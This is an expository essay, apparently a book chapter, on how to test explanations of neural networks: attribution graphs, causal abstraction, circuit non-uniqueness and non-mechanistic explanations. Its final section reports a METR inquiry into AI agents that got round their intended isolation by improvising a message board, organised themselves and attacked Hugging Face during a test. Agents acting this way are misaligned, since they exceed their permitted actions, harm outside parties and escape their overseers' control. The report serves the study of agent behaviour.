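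Even a short prompt can produce millions of these effects. A program discards the nodes with little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, which explain 20% less of the behaviour than the full set. People then label the remaining features and group those with similar roles.

Letting features write to many layers shortens the paths through the graphs. For one prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for ordinary transcoders, which are separate for each layer. But the original model may take some of the missing steps. With the ordinary transcoders, the team saw features for Copenhagen and Denmark activating each other in a chain. The new graphs can't show such a chain, even if the original model uses one.

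### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have found the state first and then its capital, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contained both routes. On the longer one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for producing the name of a capital to activate features for saying "Austin". The other route led more directly from Dallas to "Austin".

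Lindsey and colleagues checked the graph by intervening on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model produce words that were not capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

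The California experiment is the strongest of these tests because it predicts a specific new answer. Damaging almost any important part of the model might stop it from saying "Austin", but would be unlikely to make it name the capital of the state the researchers had inserted. In some similar swaps with places that aren't American states, they had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer.

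The checks on other features are less demanding than they look. The method holds part of the network fixed during an intervention, so some effects in the early layers are bound to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues point this out and give most weight to changes in the model's output. They also chose their feature groups before measuring the effects. But Ameisen and colleagues say they typically try interventions at several layers and use the layer with the largest effect, which makes success more likely. The suppression is also stronger than an ordinary ablation because it sets features to negative values, when their activations are normally zero or positive.

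A graph can also capture the general mechanism but get details wrong. For the sum 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path in Claude 3.5 Haiku that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the answer. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model's answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the last digit now came from 9 + 9 while the estimate still put the answer in the nineties. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should produce 92, with the last digit coming from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

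In another graph, Lindsey and colleagues found that the model represented a word before writing it. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit", and features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing them there and activating a feature for "green" changed the final word. The same intervention at other tokens had no effect, which ties the cause to the line break. They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, which could mean that the model doesn't always plan or that the transcoder missed some features.

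### How often the graphs work

Lindsey and colleagues report, as a rough personal estimate, that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, so readers can't tell from the Dallas graph how a graph for an arbitrary prompt would turn out. Even the successful graphs cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the method more systematically, on graphs for many prompts. They ablated features in the original model and measured how much other features changed. The graphs' estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with these changes. They also made matching changes to the original model and the corrected replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction).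 The disagreement grew considerably over further layers, so a single step in a graph is better supported than a long chain of steps.

Many failures come from holding the attention patterns fixed. If a story mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because of features marking B as the correct option, but not how the model had identified the correct option, which was the step that most needed explaining.

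When the model refused a disguised request to write malware, nearly all the nodes for the disguised words were error nodes, and the refusal could not be traced to its origin. Graphs also show only active features, but an inactive feature can be decisive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why it made up an answer may require knowing why the "can't answer" features stayed off.

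Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets others test the method by generating these graphs for language models with publicly available weights. Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 method, which divides up the weights, also covers attention heads and needs no replacement model. They edited the weights for emotion words by hand, which is closer to rebuilding the curve detectors than to the Dallas experiment because it permanently changes the network based on an account of how the network works.

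### Testing whether a network carries out an algorithm

The California swap tests a simple algorithm, "find the state, then find its capital". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a general theory of such tests. An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if one can match each of its variables to some of the network's activations so that interventions on the two have matching effects. Let π translate the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. For every intervention i in the set under test,

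π(network after i) = algorithm after π(i)

Changing the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms must give the same answer as translating the change and then running the algorithm. The algorithm may leave out most of the network's detail, but the parts it keeps must respond to changes as the network does.

To test whether the network matches the algorithm, researchers use an *interchange intervention*. They run the network on one input, the base, but set one supposed variable to the value it takes on another input, the source. They then make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the outputs. Activation patching becomes such a test when researchers have an algorithm that predicts the result.

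The network adds a and b first and then c. The base input is (1, 2, 4) and the source input is (5, 1, 2). One researcher believes that a certain unit holds a + b, which is 6 for the source, and predicts that swapping the unit's source value into the base run will give 6 + 4 = 10. The network does give 10. Another researcher believes that the unit holds b + c, which is 3 for the source, and wrongly predicts 1 + 3 = 4. Without the swap, both researchers' algorithms match the network, giving 7 for the base and 8 for the source.

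Researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs and report the share of correct predictions, the *interchange intervention accuracy*. Millière and Buckner explain that the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network at 100% and an approximate one below that. The percentage needs a baseline because, if the algorithm predicts a changed output for only 20% of the swaps, a unit that has no effect on the output will score 80%.

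What we can learn from a high score is also limited by the algorithm being tested. Geiger and colleagues show that their theory covers even methods such as LIME, which compare only inputs and outputs. They treat these methods as tests of an algorithm with no intermediate steps, so passing such a test reveals nothing about the inside of the network.

Swapping single units doesn't work when representations are distributed. In the two-unit code, a base input that is red and round has the activity (1.41, 0), and a source input that is neither has (0, 0). Swapping redness alone should leave something that is only round. But swapping u₁ gives (0, 0), which removes both properties, and swapping u₂ changes nothing. Geiger and colleagues therefore define *distributed* interchange interventions, which first describe the activity along new directions. Swapping only the amount along the diagonal for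 redness gives (0.71, −0.71), the correct activity for something that is only round.

This freedom to choose directions makes the test easier to pass. In the adding network, a researcher could swap the sum b + c at the input layer, keeping a and the difference between b and c unchanged. The inputs above would change from (1, 2, 4) to (1, 0.5, 2.5), and the network would give 4, the same output as the wrong algorithm. The wrong algorithm would pass every test of this kind, although the network never adds b and c as a separate step. The researcher can block this by requiring the variable to appear after the network's first step, where a + b has already replaced a and b. There are also proofs that almost any algorithm can pass if the test allows translations more flexible than straight directions.

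## Checking whether the explanation is true and the only one

An explanation can pass a test because the test is too easy. Researchers can check for this by applying the same methods to a system that people already understand and seeing whether the methods recover what people know about it.

### A chip that engineers understand

Jonas and Kording (2017) did this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* with the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I computer. The chip has 3,510 transistors, which act as switches. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two registers (small stores on the chip). The circuit that adds is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip so that they could record and change any transistor while it started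 up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

They began with lesions, forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether each of the three games still drew its first picture. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, and stopped only one game for 186. Each of those 186 helps carry out a simple function, such as adding, that one game needed while starting up and the others did not. It would therefore be wrong to conclude, by the usual reasoning, that some of them are "Donkey Kong transistors".

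A transistor of this kind could even pass Craver's two-way test, since disabling it stops the game and its activity may well change when the chip starts the game. Passing would correctly identify the transistor as part of what runs Donkey Kong. But naming the transistor after the game would be a mistake, because the test doesn't show what the transistor contributes.

Neuroscientists also draw *tuning curves*, which plot how often a cell fires against some property of what an animal sees. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but the five they displayed have no direct role in setting the pixel's brightness. The tuning probably arose because stages of the game differ in both brightness and transistor activity.

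Correlations were no more helpful. Most pairs among 64 transistors were almost uncorrelated, yet the whole group showed patterns that independent transistors would not have produced. Recordings of nerve cells also show weak correlations between pairs alongside patterns across the group, and researchers often take this as a clue to how the cells interact.

Some of the other findings were true. One analysis, which tests whether activity in one region predicts later activity in another, found that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip collects results. When the chip ran Pitfall, the analysis missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another analysis reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of which followed the chip's clock. Neither analysis came close to explaining how the chip adds two numbers.

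Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, since a game uses many functions at once. They also point out that someone who already suspected the chip contained adders could have searched for them. The study did not try interchange interventions, which start from this kind of hypothesis. A processor also differs from a brain, which works in parallel and can compensate for damage, so a method that fails on the chip might still work on a brain. But the study shows that sharp tuning and selective lesion effects can appear in a system where their obvious interpretation is false.

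### Networks built from a known program

To test methods designed for neural networks, a researcher can write a program first and then work out weights that carry it out. Take XOR, which is on if exactly one of two inputs is 1. This small network computes it:

h₁ = max(0, a + b), h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1), y = h₁ − 2h₂

The first unit counts how many inputs are 1, and the second is active only when both are. The output y is the first unit's value minus twice the second's, and it counts as on if it is above 0.5.

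Suppose someone who sees only the weights proposes that "h₁ counts the ones, and the output is on when the count is exactly one". This matches the output for all four inputs. But if we run the network on (1, 0) and copy in h₁ from (1, 1), the count becomes 2 while h₂ stays at 0. Under the proposal, the output should be off, but y = 2, so it is on. The proposal fails the interchange test because it leaves out the second unit, and we can confirm that this result is correct because we know the program.

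A compiler can do the same automatically for longer programs. It can also produce *transformers*, the type of network behind most language models. Because researchers know what every part does, they can count how many parts a method finds, how many it misses and how many it reports that don't exist.

Failure on compiled networks counts against a method more than success counts in its favor, because a compiler can give each variable its own place, whereas training may store features in overlapping directions. Some test networks are therefore a compromise between compiled and trained ones. *InterpBench*, which *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) cites, is a set of "semi-synthetic" transformers for evaluating interpretability methods.

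### Counting the explanations of one network

If a trained network is small enough, a computer can search for every explanation of it that meets the usual criteria, even though nobody has written down the network's program. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute XOR.

They first tried every way of deleting units and connections, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret every unit as a logic gate. A circuit can have several interpretations because a unit may take more than two values. In the network above, h₁ takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It is an OR gate if both 1 and 2 count as "on", and an AND gate if only 2 does. Only the OR interpretation fits the rest of that network. In the trained network,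 each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for units that could implement it. XOR can be computed as "a OR b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". They counted 56 such formulas of limited depth. They tested two algorithms and found 159 ways to place them in the network that passed every interchange intervention, including at least one for each algorithm.

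The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. Méloux and colleagues trained networks with two to five units per hidden layer, and over that range the median number per network rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm. The circuit counts are low estimates because the search skipped circuits that kept most of the network.

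These explanations are not necessarily rivals in the ordinary sense. Imagine an XOR network with four on–off units. Unit p computes a OR b, q computes a AND b, r computes "a without b" and s computes "b without a". The output is

y = (p − q + r + s)/2

and counts as on above 0.25. If we delete r and s, the remaining circuit computes XOR perfectly. If we delete p and q instead, so does the other half. Each half is a working circuit, and the network uses both. Anyone who presents one of them as *the* explanation is wrong, but it is also misleading to say that two incompatible explanations are equally true. Some of the 85 circuits may be related in this way.

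Part of the problem is therefore the criterion, which requires only that a circuit work on its own. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should also account for the parts it leaves out. By that standard, neither half of the four-unit network would be a complete explanation. In their experiments, choosing the simplest candidate did not single out one explanation.

The networks were tiny, and the problem might shrink in larger ones trained on more tasks. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell as they added gates, up to about four. But they also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue through each of these, so the full network has either no working circuit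 or at least 3,209.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

The units and interpretations in that search were simple. If a researcher may translate between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables in any way at all, an interchange test can become worthless. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Their theorem states that if the translation can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, then any algorithm for a task can pass every interchange intervention on any network, given five assumptions:

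- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

If there is no limit on the translation's complexity, it can work like a lookup table. It gives each activation vector a label with two parts, one for the value of the algorithm's variable and one for whatever else distinguishes the inputs. Swapping the first part between two inputs may create a label that no real input has. The table can pair this label with activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. Such activations exist by the third assumption.

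The second assumption excludes some networks. The network that adds a and b first, and then c, keeps only a + b and c after its first step. The inputs (1, 2, 4) and (2, 1, 4) both leave it with 3 and 4, although b + c is 6 for the first input and 5 for the second. No translation, however complex, can recover b + c from these numbers. But Sutter and colleagues argue that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost certainly keep all inputs distinct.

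This problem also occurs in experiments. Sutter and colleagues trained neural networks as flexible translations for Pythia language models. One task was to complete sentences with two names, such as the one about John and Mary, and the algorithm had a single variable for the order of the names. The algorithm reached 100% interchange accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task, so the translation must have learned the task itself.

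A flexible translation can also hide where a network computes something. In a small network that compares two pairs of items, straight directions matched the algorithm much better in the early layers than in the third, while flexible translations matched it nearly perfectly in every layer. Concluding that the variable exists mainly in the early layers therefore depends on assuming that the network stores it along straight directions.

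Two restrictions make the test informative again, though neither settles everything. The first allows only straight directions. Under this restriction, the score in the largest language model tested rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but they have no formal argument for preferring straight directions, and the score was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy.

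The second is to test the translation on different material. It scored low on test sentences containing names that were not in its training sentences, as a lookup table would. A researcher can also repeat the procedure on an untrained network, which serves the same purpose as the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang proposed for probes.

### Patching along a direction the network does not use

Straight directions can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give a simple example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. A network receives a number x, passes it to three hidden units and computes an output:

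h = (x, 0, x) and y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x, and x reaches it only through the third unit. The first unit varies with x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Patching the first or second unit alone does not change the output.

Now patch along the diagonal between the first two units. Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5. The hidden activity of the base is (1, 0, 1), and that of the source is (5, 0, 5). Copying only the amount along the diagonal changes the base activity to (3, 2, 1), and the output is

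y = 2·2 + 1 = 5

We would see the same result if the diagonal carried x. The first unit supplied the difference between the inputs, and patching transferred part of that difference to the second unit, which the network does not normally use.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small, on the task with two names. They searched one component in layer 8 for a direction that carries the order of the names. Earlier work had found that this component contributes little to the task. Patching the direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the whole component increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot reach the output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%.

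They also searched the model's *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer adds its output. A direction there reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. The reduction was still 127.5% after the disconnected portion was removed, so this direction does seem to carry the order of the names.

The same effect could explain how Hase and colleagues were able to edit facts in layers that had little to do with recalling them. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of weight change Meng and colleagues used. An edit can therefore work by using an idle direction, even if the fact was not stored in the weights it changes.

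In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that this definition of an illusion also covers explanations that people would find intuitive and desirable, and that the illusions found in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their directions. Makelov and colleagues accept part of the first point for their three-unit network, where the diagonal can take the role of the genuine direction if one describes the network's activity along different axes. In GPT-2, however, the new axes would have to mix activity from separate components.

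According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also argue that such explanations are still useful for predicting and controlling a model. This is a fair defence if the goal is only to control the output, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how the model produced its answer, because the activity (3, 2, 1) never occurs unless someone intervenes.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

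Choosing between explanations would be easier if a program could find the best one, but there may be no fast way to do so. A network with 100 units has about 10³⁰ subsets of units, although clever methods can often avoid trying every possibility. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies whether a fast method exists for this problem. Méloux and colleagues cite it for the claim that listing all the circuits of a complex model is intractable.

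Finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's output can be hard. Suppose the output is on if at least one of three units is on. Unit A is on for inputs 1 to 3, B for inputs 4 to 6, and C for inputs 2 to 5. The smallest circuit that gives the right output for all six inputs is A and B. A search that starts with the unit that is on for the most inputs will choose C, and will then also need A for input 1 and B for input 6. With many units and inputs, this becomes the *set cover* problem, and no known method always finds the smallest answer quickly.

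These results concern the worst case, the hardest networks anyone could construct. Trained networks might be easier. An imperfect method may also be good enough. In the example, deleting one unit at a time, and restoring it if the output changes, quickly leads to A and B. Checking a proposed circuit on a list of inputs is also much easier than finding one, because checking takes only one run per input. But checking that no smaller circuit exists can be as hard as finding the smallest. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which cites Adolfi and colleagues, is about automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

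An explanation can be hard to find and still be the only one, though Méloux and colleagues suggest that hardness might leave explanations permanently undetermined. A large network could have many explanations that are easy to find, or a single best one that nobody can find. In the example with A, B and C, the smallest circuit is unique, although the general problem is hard.

### Several right answers or real rivals

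In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Iwan Williams and colleagues question the assumption that each network has one true division into parts. Biologists, for example, study the same animal as a set of organs, cells or molecules. Williams and colleagues defend *explanatory pluralism*, the view that understanding a system often takes several models with different aims. They would judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. On this view, feature splitting is a problem only if we assume there is one correct list of features.

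Ayonrinde and Jaburi disagree. They argue that a network has a unique ideal explanation, its "ur-explanation", in terms of the structures it has learned.

The first XOR network above supports the pluralists. One can describe it as "the count of ones minus twice the overlap" or as "OR but not AND". The first description predicts the exact output after any swap of the hidden units, while the second predicts only whether the output is on. The two never contradict each other, and which is better depends on how much detail someone needs.

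Pluralism is less convincing as a reply to Méloux and colleagues, because they compared only explanations with the same purpose and the same kind of description. In such cases, it helps to ask whether the explanations predict different results for some intervention. The two algorithms proposed for the adding network did, so they conflict. The swap described earlier ruled out the one that starts with b + c.

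The explanations of the four-unit network conflict only if each is meant to be complete. Someone who thinks the network relies entirely on p and q must predict that it will fail without them, but it doesn't. If each explanation is meant to describe only one of two routes, both are right.

Two explanations might also make the same predictions about every possible intervention. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. Someone who wants to repair a network could then use either explanation. Much more often, two explanations make the same predictions only about the interventions tried so far, and the next experiment may distinguish between them.

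Pluralism also can't settle a dispute about a particular fact. Suppose two explanations of a refused loan conflict on whether the applicant's postcode affected the decision. An auditor can't accept both just because each is useful for some purpose.

### Checks before accepting an explanation

Nobody can list all the alternative explanations of a large network, so there will rarely be good evidence that an explanation is the only one. Researchers can still rule out many false explanations with the checks below. The fifth check applies only to explanations that rely on a direction.

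1. Apply the method to a network with a known program, preferably one in which two parts can do the same job, and see whether it finds both.
2. Repeat the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the network. The explanation should score much worse there.
3. Write down what the explanation predicts for several interventions before running them, and use inputs unlike those that led to the explanation.
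4. Run the proposed circuit without the rest of the network, then the rest of the network without the circuit. If both still do the task, the explanation is incomplete.
5. Remove the portion of the direction that can't reach the output and patch again. Most of the effect should remain.
6. Search for a second explanation that passes the same tests, for example by starting the search from a different point. If there is one, look for an intervention on which the two disagree.
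7. Label each part by what it computes, and check that the label still fits when the network does a different task.

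## Explaining the whole when its parts do not separate

The checks on a proposed circuit help only if the network has parts with separate functions. In some networks nobody may ever find such parts, and a list of parts wouldn't answer some questions anyway. Some explanations refer instead to the shape of a network or its data, how its activity changes over time, the training that produced it, or a rule that every member of a group follows.

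### Topological explanation

*Topological* properties are those that survive stretching and squeezing but not tearing. A ring still has a hole however far someone stretches it. For a set of connected points, the word also covers the pattern of connections, such as how many steps separate two points. Rabiza (2026), in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, takes four conditions from the philosopher Daniel Kostić. The fact that a is F topologically explains why b is G if and only if

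1. a is F, where F is a topological property;
2. b is G, where G is an empirical property;
3. if a had been F′ instead of F, b would have been G′ instead of G;
4. the fact that a is F answers the question of why b is G.

Often a and b are the same system. The third condition excludes mere correlations. A falling barometer reliably precedes a storm, but forcing the needle up would not prevent it, so the reading doesn't explain the storm.

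Rabiza's simplest example comes from Olah (2014). Each input is a number x. Class A lies between −1/3 and 1/3, and class B lies on both sides of it, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. A network with one hidden unit can't separate the classes. The unit is *monotonic*, meaning that its activation only rises or only falls as x increases. Its activation for anything in A therefore lies between its activations for the two halves of B, so no cut-off at the output unit can put A on one side and all of B on the other. Extra layers don't help if each has only one such unit, because the result is still monotonic.

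With two hidden units the task is easy. One switches on when x is above −1/2, and the other when x is above 1/2.

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left half of B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right half of B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A cut-off at 0.5 on the last column separates the classes.

In Kostić's terms, the network has one hidden unit, it fails to classify the data, it would succeed with two, and citing the number of units answers the question of why it fails. A second unit only makes success possible, since training still has to find the right weights. But with one unit the network is certain to fail, and no experiment is needed to establish this.

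The corresponding case in two dimensions is a disc of class A inside a ring of class B, which takes three hidden units to separate. Rabiza infers that n-dimensional data need n + 1 units in general, but the argument works only when one class surrounds the other. If A were all the negative numbers and B all the positive ones, one unit would be enough.

Defenders of mechanisms can reasonably object that hidden units are parts. In the network that succeeds, each unit has a function, and the table describes a small mechanism. Rabiza agrees that in such a small network the topology and the causal structure coincide. But no part of the one-unit network is faulty. The unit works as well as any monotonic unit could, and a limit on every network of that shape explains the failure.

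Evidence from larger networks is weaker, because most studies report only correlations. For instance, Corneanu and colleagues (2020) used the topology of the correlations between units in image networks to predict the networks' accuracy on new data, with errors of 4.6 to 8.45%. Rabiza calls such results candidate explanations, because nobody changed the topology to see whether accuracy would change.

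Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2019) found that the first-layer weights of image networks tend to form a loop of edge detectors, with the edge's orientation rotating around the loop, and that networks with a clearer loop did better on new data. They then built an ideal loop into the first layer of a network and trained the other layers on one set of digit images. On a different set, this network was substantially more accurate than networks with random or freely trained first layers. This is good evidence that the loop helps, although they did not test the effect of removing a loop that a network had already learned.

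### Fixed points and memory

Topology leaves out time, which matters most in a *recurrent* network, where the units' outputs return as inputs. The network's activity can therefore keep changing after the external input stops. A *dynamical* explanation describes how that activity changes and where it settles.

A state that the network's own calculation leaves unchanged is a *fixed point*. One unit that feeds back into itself is enough to show how fixed points work. Let its next activation be

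h′ = tanh(2h + x)

where h is the present activation, x is the input, and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. With no input, the fixed points are 0 and about 0.96 and −0.96. If the unit starts at 0.1, it moves to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94, and settles at 0.96. If it starts at −0.1, it settles at −0.96. So the outer points are stable, and zero is unstable because the smallest push sends the activity away from it.

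The unit now retains the sign of its last strong input. Suppose it is at 0.96 and receives an input of −3 for one step. Its activation drops to −0.80, then settles at −0.96 and stays there. An input of −1 would instead lower it only to 0.72, and it would climb back to 0.96. The fixed points explain both why the sign is retained and why weak inputs have no lasting effect.

Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, trained a recurrent network with three inputs and three outputs. Each input carried occasional positive or negative pulses, and each output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse on its own input. They then used a program to search for fixed points, which are patterns of activity across all the units that change barely or not at all. They found eight stable ones, one for each combination of the three signs. Between these were other fixed points that draw activity in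 from most directions but push it away along at least one. The network passed near them when a pulse switched it from one memory to another.

In this explanation, no single unit stores a sign. It also predicts that the network will return to the old memory after a small push to its activity and switch to another after a large enough one. It doesn't explain how the individual weights produce these fixed points. It doesn't rule out parts either, because each output is a weighted sum of the units, so one can read each of the three signs from a direction in the network's activity.

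### Whether dynamics replaces parts

Some cognitive scientists have argued that dynamical explanation should replace the search for parts. The best-known example is the philosopher Tim van Gelder's comparison of two devices for keeping a steam engine at a constant speed, which Bechtel discusses. One is an imaginary computer program that regulates the speed through a series of separate operations. The other is the governor associated with James Watt, in which a spindle with hinged arms turns with the engine's flywheel. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage begins to close the steam valve. When it slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

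Van Gelder held that only the program is *homuncular*, meaning that its components each perform an operation, like little agents. He proposed that cognition might be more like the governor.

Bechtel replies that the governor has parts with jobs too. The valve controls the steam, and the arms turn the engine's speed into an angle that the linkage can use. Any explanation of why the governor needs arms has to mention that conversion. Bechtel concedes that someone thinking about the task in advance wouldn't list these jobs. He concludes that researchers should find out what the parts of a brain do, instead of assuming that each part handles a step in their own analysis of the task.

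Bechtel is right about the governor, but his list of jobs doesn't show whether the engine will settle at one speed or keep speeding up and slowing down. That depends on how strongly and how quickly the parts affect each other, and you need equations for the whole loop to work it out. In this case the two kinds of explanation need each other, as he concludes himself. He considers them incompatible only if dynamicists insist that everything in the system depends on everything else to the same degree.

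Bechtel's other example is a hypothesis about language by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. Electrical stimulation of different areas of the cortex interrupts speech in different ways, and areas whose stimulation has the same effect form concentric regions. Deacon suggested that recurrent connections join the areas in each region, so that their activity settles together before they pass a result on. Dynamics would then explain what happens inside each region, and decomposition would explain what each region contributes to the others. Deacon's proposal is still a hypothesis, and a governor's parts are much easier to see than a trained network's. Bechtel's argument shows that the two approaches are compatible, but it doesn't show that every network has parts worth finding.

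### Explaining a network by its training

Lillicrap and Kording doubted that anyone could compress a trained network into readable rules, and proposed describing how it came about instead. Such a description gives the network's architecture, its training objective (such as low error on labelled images) and the learning rule that adjusts its weights. They contrasted this short program with the millions of trained weights. They conjectured that brains also have a compact description of this kind, and that neuroscientists would learn more from studying development and learning than from cataloguing what cells respond to.

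The proposal works well for the hospital manager who wanted to know why training produced an accurate classifier. It also supports predictions. For example, Hinton and colleagues could say in advance that teaching a network about chimpanzees would change its predictions about gorillas. Someone who wants to know how different data would have changed the network can retrain it on that data.

A network's code and training data can't by themselves explain to a doctor why it classified one scan as dense and another differently, because they are the same for every scan.

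Nor does the recipe determine what happens inside. Imagine a network with one hidden unit and no threshold:

h = w₁x and y = w₂h

Suppose a network multiplies an input x by one weight to get the value of a hidden unit, then multiplies that value by a second weight to get the output y. It is trained to make y equal to x. Any two weights whose product is 1 do this perfectly, so training could end with (1, 1), (2, 0.5) or (−1, −1). For an input of 3, the hidden unit's value would then be 3, 6 or −3. Which one it is depends on the starting weights as well as the objective. This is why three versions of NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text, ended up with different weights.

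A better theory of training might narrow this gap. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that researchers who look for mechanisms have mostly described what networks learned and done much less to explain how and why those mechanisms form. Researchers could also use such a theory to test an assumption behind sparse autoencoders, that each feature matters for only a small fraction of inputs. The theory would complement the study of trained networks, since researchers have to identify a mechanism before they can explain how it formed.

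### How ants find the shorter path

A system can also have obvious parts without any division of labour among them. In many ant species, foragers leave a scent on the ground, and other ants tend to follow the stronger scent. In *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, Goss and colleagues (1989) placed a bridge with a short branch and a long one between a nest and some food. In most trials nearly all the ants ended up taking the short branch, although no ant had compared the two.

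Deneubourg and colleagues (1990), in *The Self-Organizing Exploratory Pattern of the Argentine Ant*, described the ants' choices with a simple rule. If S ants have already marked the short branch and L ants the long one, the next ant takes the short branch with probability

(20 + S)² / [(20 + S)² + (20 + L)²]

At first there is no scent, and an ant is equally likely to take either branch. Suppose that 40 ants set out, 20 on each branch, and that they return the way they came, marking the path in both directions. The ants on the short branch get back first, when S is 40 and L is 20, so the next ant chooses the short branch with a probability of 69%. As more ants choose it, the difference grows, and when S reaches 100, with L still at 20, the probability is 90%.

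The rule also predicts when a colony will get stuck on the longer path. If only the long branch is open at first and 180 ants mark it, an ant that reaches a newly opened short branch will take it only 1% of the time, because the ants respond to scent and not to distance.

So the colony's choice of path can be explained even though no ant made that choice for the colony. The explanation requires the rule, the layout of the bridge and the order of events. Dissecting a single ant would reveal how it follows a scent, but not why the colony prefers the short branch. The explanation still refers to parts and what they do, although the ants all have the same job, and Povich and Craver would accept it as a mechanism.

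### METR's inquiry into a group of AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents running in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An *agent* here is a language model that uses software tools to work through a long task by itself. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they improvised a message board. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reconstructed what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

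Nobody had put any agent in charge, but leaders emerged. The agent that started the board handed its work over to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. During its active periods, the newcomer sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Other agents took on a similar role once the attack began.

Some of the group's organisation spread by copying, much as an ants' scent trail does. On 9 July one agent set up a personal mailbox, but no other agent ever wrote to it. About five hours later another agent, struggling with the number of messages on the main board, apparently had the same idea independently. The next day an agent looked at a third mailbox, noted in its reasoning that a mailbox would make messages easier to find, and made its own. No coordinator had ordered the change. Unlike ants, the agents can argue, refuse and delegate, so no single rule like the one for scent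 could describe them all.

METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts showing each agent's actions and *chain of thought*, the text a model writes while working out what to do. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts in which agents had written them. They concluded that their transcripts came from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity and contained a bit over 90% of that activity.

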